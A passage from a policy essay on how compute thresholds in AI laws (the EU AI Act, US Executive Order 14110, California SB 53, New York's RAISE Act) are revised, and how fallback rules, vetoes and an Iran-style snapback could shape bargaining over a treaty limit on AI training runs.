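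Meanwhile, the EU amended the act through the full legislative procedure. The Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became law on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. It did not change the compute threshold. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act to change it, even though that procedure is supposed to be faster than full legislation.

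The delay is surprising because a higher threshold would give companies fewer duties and the Commission fewer models to examine. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a reason to keep its old figures, because lower ones would have meant more inspections, but leaving the threshold unchanged adds to the Commission's work each year.

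The Commission may have waited because an outdated number does limited harm when companies can ask for exemptions. It may also have doubted that compute was still the right measure, or preferred not to release models from scrutiny just as enforcement began. It did not reach a decision even though it had a quick procedure for doing so. A treaty body that had to lower a limit against the wishes of affected companies would probably find it harder to act.

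### The American order of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler noted that no publicly known model then met that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

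The order set these figures as a starting point and told the commerce secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The secretary had to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, but did not need the approval of Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept the general figure of 10^26.

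President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The threshold had lasted less than 15 months. Because the order rested on presidential authority, the next president could cancel the whole system as easily as the department could have updated the threshold.

A Commerce Department export rule from the same month came closer to indexing. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any less powerful than the best model with openly available weights. As open models improved, the restriction would have loosened without a new decision. The department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. A treaty that held capability at a fixed level could not use this method, because each violation that ended in a public release would raise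 the limit for everyone.

Congress has not enacted a general reporting threshold to replace the one in Biden's order. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require the Department of Energy to evaluate models above the same 10^26 threshold.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing how they manage catastrophic risks.

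The law sets a timetable for reviewing the threshold but gives no official the power to change it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions. Any change then requires a new law. Most bills passed in one year take effect the following January, so a threshold recommended at the start of 2027 would normally apply from 2028. The largest training runs might grow fourfold during the year in between.

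An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, set the same figure but would have let a state agency replace it from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The agency could have lowered the figure, but that did not resolve his objection.

Senate Bill 53 is more specific than the EU's act about what makes a good threshold. California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. A treaty's technical body could use much the same list and also be required to estimate how dangerous models just below the proposed threshold would be.

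New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This addressed one of the main gaps in a compute threshold without requiring officials to designate each model. The act had no procedure for revising these figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely, including by adopting that law's $500 million revenue test. A legislature can evidently change a threshold quickly when it has already reached a deal with the governor.

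| Law | Threshold in operations | Who can change it | Time needed | Direction | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after adoption | Either, but the definition points upwards | Technological developments; advice from national experts |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | The commerce secretary | No fixed period | Either | None specified |
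| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | Usually about a year | Either | Scientific literature, standards, and how simple and verifiable the test is |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 10^26 and $100 million | The legislature | No fixed period | Either | None specified |

Ansari notes that the European and American rules rely on the compute figures that companies report and have no independent technical way to check them. That is tolerable when exceeding the threshold only means more paperwork. Under a treaty ban, companies would have a much stronger reason to underreport.

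### What a treaty could borrow

The Commission can change its threshold but has no deadline for doing so. California's officials do face a deadline, but they cannot change the state's threshold themselves. A treaty could require its technical body to adopt a new threshold by a fixed date each year. The conference of the parties could then have three months to reject it by majority vote.

The rule on revoking the Commission's power would also be useful in a treaty. States might be more willing to let experts set the threshold if they knew the conference could end the arrangement at any time. Because revocation would leave the latest threshold in force, a group of states could not use it to undo a reduction they had failed to stop.

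In the United States, Congress could not have the same right of objection as the European Parliament. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress cancel a decision by the executive. To cancel such a decision, Congress has to pass a new law, which the president can veto. The waiting period for raising the computer export threshold complied with this ruling by giving Congress time to pass such a law. A treaty could include a similar waiting period to give each national legislature time to respond under its own rules.

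The hardest part for a treaty to copy is the authority above the body that sets the threshold. A delegated act binds companies in all 27 member states without ratification, because those states have accepted that EU law overrides their own. The Commission answers to an elected parliament and to the member states' governments. It can fine companies that disobey, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. An American agency similarly works under laws that Congress can change and courts can enforce.

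The parties to an AI treaty would have no such superior. They could create a technical body with the Commission's powers and a conference with the right to overrule it, but the conference would consist of the governments whose companies the threshold limited. If the technical body cut the limit to 10^23 FLOP and the conference let the cut stand, the United States could still refuse to apply it, and no court could compel an American company to obey. The other governments would have to persuade or pressure the United States.

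## What happens when the parties cannot agree

A treaty can settle in advance which compute threshold applies while the parties argue about a new one, though it can't force a great power to apply a lower threshold. A government that likes the fallback threshold has little reason to compromise, so the fallback rule can matter more than the number of votes a revision needs.

### Bargaining against a fallback

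Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the logic for local budgets. In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law determines how much the schools may spend. Their sequel, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), calls this amount the reversion point.

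Suppose the officials need the vote of a resident who would like to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejection leaves the schools with $8 million, the resident will accept any budget up to $12 million. If it leaves them with nothing, the resident will accept up to $20 million. The officials can therefore get a larger budget approved when the fallback is worse for the resident.

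Oregon let each district spend a set amount without a vote. This amount grew by 6 per cent a year from a 1916 base, so a base of $10,000 would have reached about $370,000 by 1978. But many districts had a low base, and a rejected budget often left them with nothing. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would spend more, other things equal. They also warned that "sunset" laws, which end public programmes unless legislators renew them, could strengthen the agencies they were meant to restrain, because few legislators would let an important programme disappear.

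The model has a single vote and a proposer who knows what every voter wants. Governments negotiating a treaty can make counter-offers and bluff, so the model is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size.

In a treaty, several states may be able to block a proposal. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. According to *Veto Players*, a textbook chapter on the theory, policy tends to be more stable when there are more veto players and their preferences differ more. However, if deadlock leaves a compute threshold unchanged, the capability it permits can still change.

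### Two states and a falling limit

Suppose two states each have a veto over changes to the limit on training runs. State A wants a limit of 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, which counts efficiency gains since the treaty's first day, and state B wants 10^25. The limit starts at 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency triples every year and the written limit stays the same, the effective compute it allows also triples every year. Its exponent rises by about 0.48 a year, so it reaches B's preferred 10^25 after about 2.1 years.

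At the first yearly meeting, the effective limit is almost 24.5, and A asks for a cut. B refuses because the limit is rising towards 25, the level B wants. B refuses again at the second meeting, when the limit is just below 25. B wants a cut only after the limit passes 25, and then only back to 25.

Now suppose that an index divides the compute threshold by three every year unless both states agree to stop it. B asks to stop it, and A refuses. After 2.1 years the treaty permits runs of only 10^23 FLOP, but the effective limit is unchanged because these runs give the capability that 10^24 FLOP gave at the start. Both states have the same goals and vetoes as before, but A, rather than B, now gets its way.

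Once both states want a change, each gains from being the one to propose it. If the number never changes, the effective limit is 25.4 at the third meeting. Assuming B dislikes a limit that is too low as much as one that is too high by the same amount, it prefers any limit between 24.6 and 25.4 to leaving the number unchanged. A can therefore get 24.6 with a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, which means cutting the number from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If B makes the proposal, it will propose cutting the number only to 3.7 × 10^23.

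A third state with a veto changes the outcome only if its preference lies outside the range between A's and B's. A state that wants 24.5 has no effect, but one that wants 26 can block cuts for 4.2 years instead of 2.1. The effect of enlarging the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore depend on what each new member wanted.

The index might also be wrong, and it is easier to correct if it is too fast than if it is too slow. If it cuts the threshold threefold a year while efficiency grows sixfold, the effective limit rises by 0.3 a year, and B can block a correction for more than three years. If efficiency grows only 2.1-fold, the effective limit falls below 24. Neither state wants that, so they can agree to slow the index.

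### Six fallback rules

The table shows the effective limit after two years in which A and B agree on nothing.

| Fallback rule | Effective limit after two years | Who gains from refusing to agree | Similar arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old number stays | Almost 25 | B | MIRI's November 2025 agreement |
| A schedule or index continues | 24, if it matches the efficiency gain | A | Airline compensation limits |
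| The technical body's number applies provisionally | Whatever the body sets | The state closer to the body's view | MIRI's emergency power, for thirty days |
| A last-resort vote decides | Whatever the majority sets | The state with more allies | The Montreal Protocol |
| The limit or the treaty lapses | None | The state that needs a limit less | New START |
| Each state sets its own number | 24 in A, 25 in B | B | National export controls outside the Wassenaar list |

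Letting the technical body set a provisional threshold does not automatically favour either state, but it gives both a reason to fight over who runs the body. If the two states must agree on its head, either can block an appointment and leave the post vacant, which would stop the body from issuing new thresholds. The treaty could prevent this by keeping the previous head in office until the parties agree on a successor.

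A last-resort vote takes away both vetoes, which the United States and China would hardly accept for their own training limits.

If the limit lapses, A is in the same position as the resident facing closed schools. Suppose companies would train models at an effective 27 without a limit. A would then accept almost any limit below that, and B would not need to wait two years to get 25. A treaty with a fixed term has the same weakness each time it comes up for renewal. New START, for example, has now expired after its one permitted extension.

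The permission to train could lapse instead, for example if chips needed a new licence that depended on a current agreement. Suppose no run above an effective 22 could then go ahead. A would dislike this less than B would, but both would prefer a deal. A could get 24 if it made the final proposal, and B could get 25 if B made it. A fallback that hurts everyone mainly helps whoever makes the final proposal.

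When each state sets its own limit, B can immediately permit training at 25. A's companies have to stay at 24, but A remains exposed to models trained in B. A would also face pressure at home to match B's looser limit, so even A might not keep the common limit for long.

### A threshold that should rise

A threshold for reporting the leading models reverses the positions. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP and developers must report runs above 10^26. State B wants to keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, while state A wants it to fall to a hundredth so that it covers more developers. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold left at 10^26 will be a hundredth of the largest run after about 1.7 years. This time A gains from delay and refuses every increase until then. If an index raises the threshold in line with the largest run unless both states agree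 to stop it, the threshold stays at a tenth, as B wants.

In a treaty with both a ban threshold and a reporting threshold, each state could block a change the other wanted, so both would have something to trade. B could accept a lower ban threshold in return for A's agreement to a higher reporting threshold. Such trades would be easier if the parties had to revise both numbers at the same meeting. But B might care much more about keeping its power to block a lower ban threshold than about avoiding extra reports, so A's offer might not be enough to persuade it.

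### The Iran snapback

The "snapback" in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) is a fallback designed so that nobody could veto it. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously to endorse a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted inspections in return for relief from UN sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, a permanent member could normally have vetoed new sanctions.

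Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* how the resolution got around this:

1. A state that took part in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. Within ten days, the Council receives a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If the Council does not adopt a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return.

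A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the draft, and no one could block their return. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto. The index in the two-state example works similarly, because the limit tightens unless both states agree that it shouldn't.

Russia and China voted for the resolution even though it took away their usual veto. It restricted Iran rather than their own industries, and it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Under a compute treaty, the United States and China would have to accept a similar rule for their own companies, possibly for decades.

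### The snapback in use

The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger the snapback in 2020. Britain, France and Germany wrote that this attempt "would be incapable of legal effect", according to the research organisation Crisis Group. The Council's president agreed that the United States was no longer a participant and could not use the mechanism.

By 2025, Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits. After Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites in June, it suspended cooperation with inspectors. The three European governments had to act before the mechanism expired in October, because Russia or China could veto any later attempt to restore the sanctions. They offered to extend the mechanism by six months if Iran resumed talks and addressed concerns about transparency.

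France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, noted that this timetable would let the process finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. A compute treaty could avoid such concerns about timing by letting a new threshold take effect without any action by a national official.

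On 19 September, the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension lost by the same margin. The European governments and the United States say the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

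### The dispute over its validity

Iran, Russia and China argue that the old sanctions never returned and that they ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. At the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

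The nuclear deal, which the Council annexed to the resolution, has its own complaints process. The most specific objection from Iran and its supporters is that a state must complete this process before it notifies the Council. A joint commission gets 15 days, foreign ministers another 15 and an advisory board 15 more, after which the commission has five days to consider the board's opinion. The European governments started the process in 2020, but Sedehi reports that the commission never met on the complaint. Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance.

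The text of the resolution favours the British reading, because its snapback paragraph mentions only the notification and the 30 days. But the European governments had earlier relied on the complaints process when they rejected Iran's reasons for reducing its compliance. If they had started the full 50-day process on 28 August 2025, it would have ended on 17 October, one day before the snapback expired.

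Iran also accused the Europeans of negotiating in bad faith and argued that they had forfeited their rights by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has generally been reluctant to accept such arguments. The disagreement was still open in September 2026, when Russia again told the Council that the resolution had expired, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

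A compute treaty can avoid much of this by tying the fallback to a date. The snapback depended on an accusation, so the parties could dispute who was entitled to make it, whether the accused had broken the deal and which steps had to come first. If the threshold falls every 1 January unless the parties agree otherwise, no accusation is needed. The treaty should also set out the whole procedure in one place and keep the fallback in force for as long as the limit, so that no state uses it early for fear of losing it.

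### Sanctions without monitoring

Even a valid fallback needs people to carry it out. All Council members sit on the sanctions committee for Iran, which decides by consensus. Under its rules, a proposal passes if nobody objects within ten days, and even a meeting's agenda needs consensus. Russia and China can therefore stop the committee from adding names to the sanctions list or dealing with violations.

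The snapback also restored a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the panel never started work. The UN secretary-general proposed members, but the Council could not reach the consensus needed to appoint them (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate for a year, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it.

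The sanctions still give willing governments a legal basis to act against Iran. France has said it will study how to enforce them, and one possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council, made up of Western states, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). A similar team replaced the UN panel on North Korea after a Russian veto ended that panel's mandate in 2024. States that deny the sanctions exist are unlikely to cooperate with such a team.

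A compute treaty could fail in the same way if the threshold fell automatically but inspections still required agreement. MIRI's draft would be vulnerable even if its threshold were indexed, because the Executive Council needs consensus to adopt the Technical Body's budget and appoint that body's Director-General. A government that couldn't stop the threshold from falling could block the budget for checking compliance. The treaty should therefore keep the last budget, current staff and existing inspection rights in place until the parties agree on new ones. The budget would also have to grow as the threshold fell.

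### What a strict fallback costs

A state that expects a strict fallback will ask for something in return when it signs. In the two-state example, suppose each state values every power of ten equally and looks five years ahead. If the fallback leaves the number unchanged, the effective limit rises to 10^25 FLOP in 2.1 years and then stays there, assuming B proposes the later cuts. The exponent averages about 24.8 over the five years. An index that starts at 10^24 FLOP would keep the effective limit at that level throughout. B could therefore demand an opening limit of 10^24.8, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, in return for accepting the index.

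The average limit would then be the same as without the index. A benefits from the index only if B demands less than full compensation, or if A values a steady limit more than one that starts strict and loosens. If the treaty is meant to prevent a specific dangerous capability, A has good reason to want a steady limit, because a low average does not help once the limit has risen past the danger point. But if B insists on compensation, the negotiations may take longer, and nothing limits training in the meantime.

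A state might also refuse to join. If the index divided the threshold by three each year, a US senator asked to ratify a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to accept that it could fall to 4 × 10^21 in five years without another vote in Congress. The senator might prefer a higher fixed limit even if it allowed more dangerous models later, because it would be easier to explain to voters and companies.

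A state that has joined the treaty can still leave, so its alternative to a deal is the fallback or withdrawal, whichever it prefers. If B would rather leave than accept an effective limit below 23.5, a stricter fallback gains A nothing. Finke assumes that the parties have no technical means of stopping each other's AI development, in which case a state that breaks the agreement mainly harms its own reputation. Finke therefore warns that violations are more likely if an agreement leaves governments too little room to change their minds.

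The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after deciding that the limits on missile defence no longer suited it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many states do not recognise the withdrawal. Iranian officials warned before the snapback that it could lead Iran to leave the same treaty.

Allowing withdrawal but penalizing it, for example by ending the state's access to advanced chips, would be better than omitting any right to withdraw. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies the right. If leaving were barred, a government that wanted to leave might break the limit without giving the others the warning that a notice period would provide.

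### Limits on what a fallback can do

A cap on each reduction lets a government calculate the worst case before it signs. If the threshold can fall by at most a factor of three a year, one set at 10^24 FLOP can't fall below 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in the first two years. A floor in the main text would limit the total fall. Once the threshold reached the floor, the parties would have to agree on something else or let the effective limit rise. They should start that negotiation well before then, while both states still have something to lose from delay.

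The parties also need compulsory review dates, since a schedule set at the start will probably be wrong. The IAEA's repeated decisions to keep its old figures suggest that requiring a review isn't enough, so each review should end with a published estimate of how far the effective limit has moved and a vote on any change to the schedule. If the vote fails, the existing schedule continues, so a state gains nothing by refusing to attend or disputing the agenda.

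An agreed exception should not become the limit that applies when the parties later fail to agree. *Running against the status quo* (Ingberman, 1985) studies repeated votes under a "status quo reversion rule", in which the last agreed level applies if the next proposal fails. Under this rule, if one party agreed to raise the limit for a year so companies could train a defensive cybersecurity model, another could keep the higher limit by blocking its removal. The treaty could instead return to the original schedule when the exception ends.

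Requiring different majorities to tighten and loosen the limit can protect the schedule. Because blocking a cut loosens the effective limit, the treaty should define "tightening" and "loosening" by comparing each proposal with the number on the schedule. If the scheduled limit falls threefold a year, keeping last year's number would count as loosening.

The number would then follow the schedule without a vote, and the compromise suggested by the Montreal Protocol's 1987 rules could apply to any departure from it. Slowing or stopping the schedule would need the consent of both the United States and China. A faster cut would need the support of two-thirds of the parties, including at least one of those two countries. In the example, B could not keep the number from falling, and A could cut it faster only by persuading enough other states.

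A country could abuse the power to cut faster. If the treaty leaves existing models in use, as MIRI's draft does, the country with the best models loses least from a very low limit, so it could vote for deep cuts to keep its rival from catching up and present them as a safety measure. The cap and the floor would restrict this, and the parties could allow a faster cut only after the technical body found that a model below the current limit had a dangerous capability. China would probably still want a veto over faster cuts while American models were ahead, and might not sign without one. Drafters may therefore have to require both Chinese and American consent to speed up or slow down the schedule.

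For a reporting threshold, the schedule should raise the number each year, and keeping it lower should require the larger majority.
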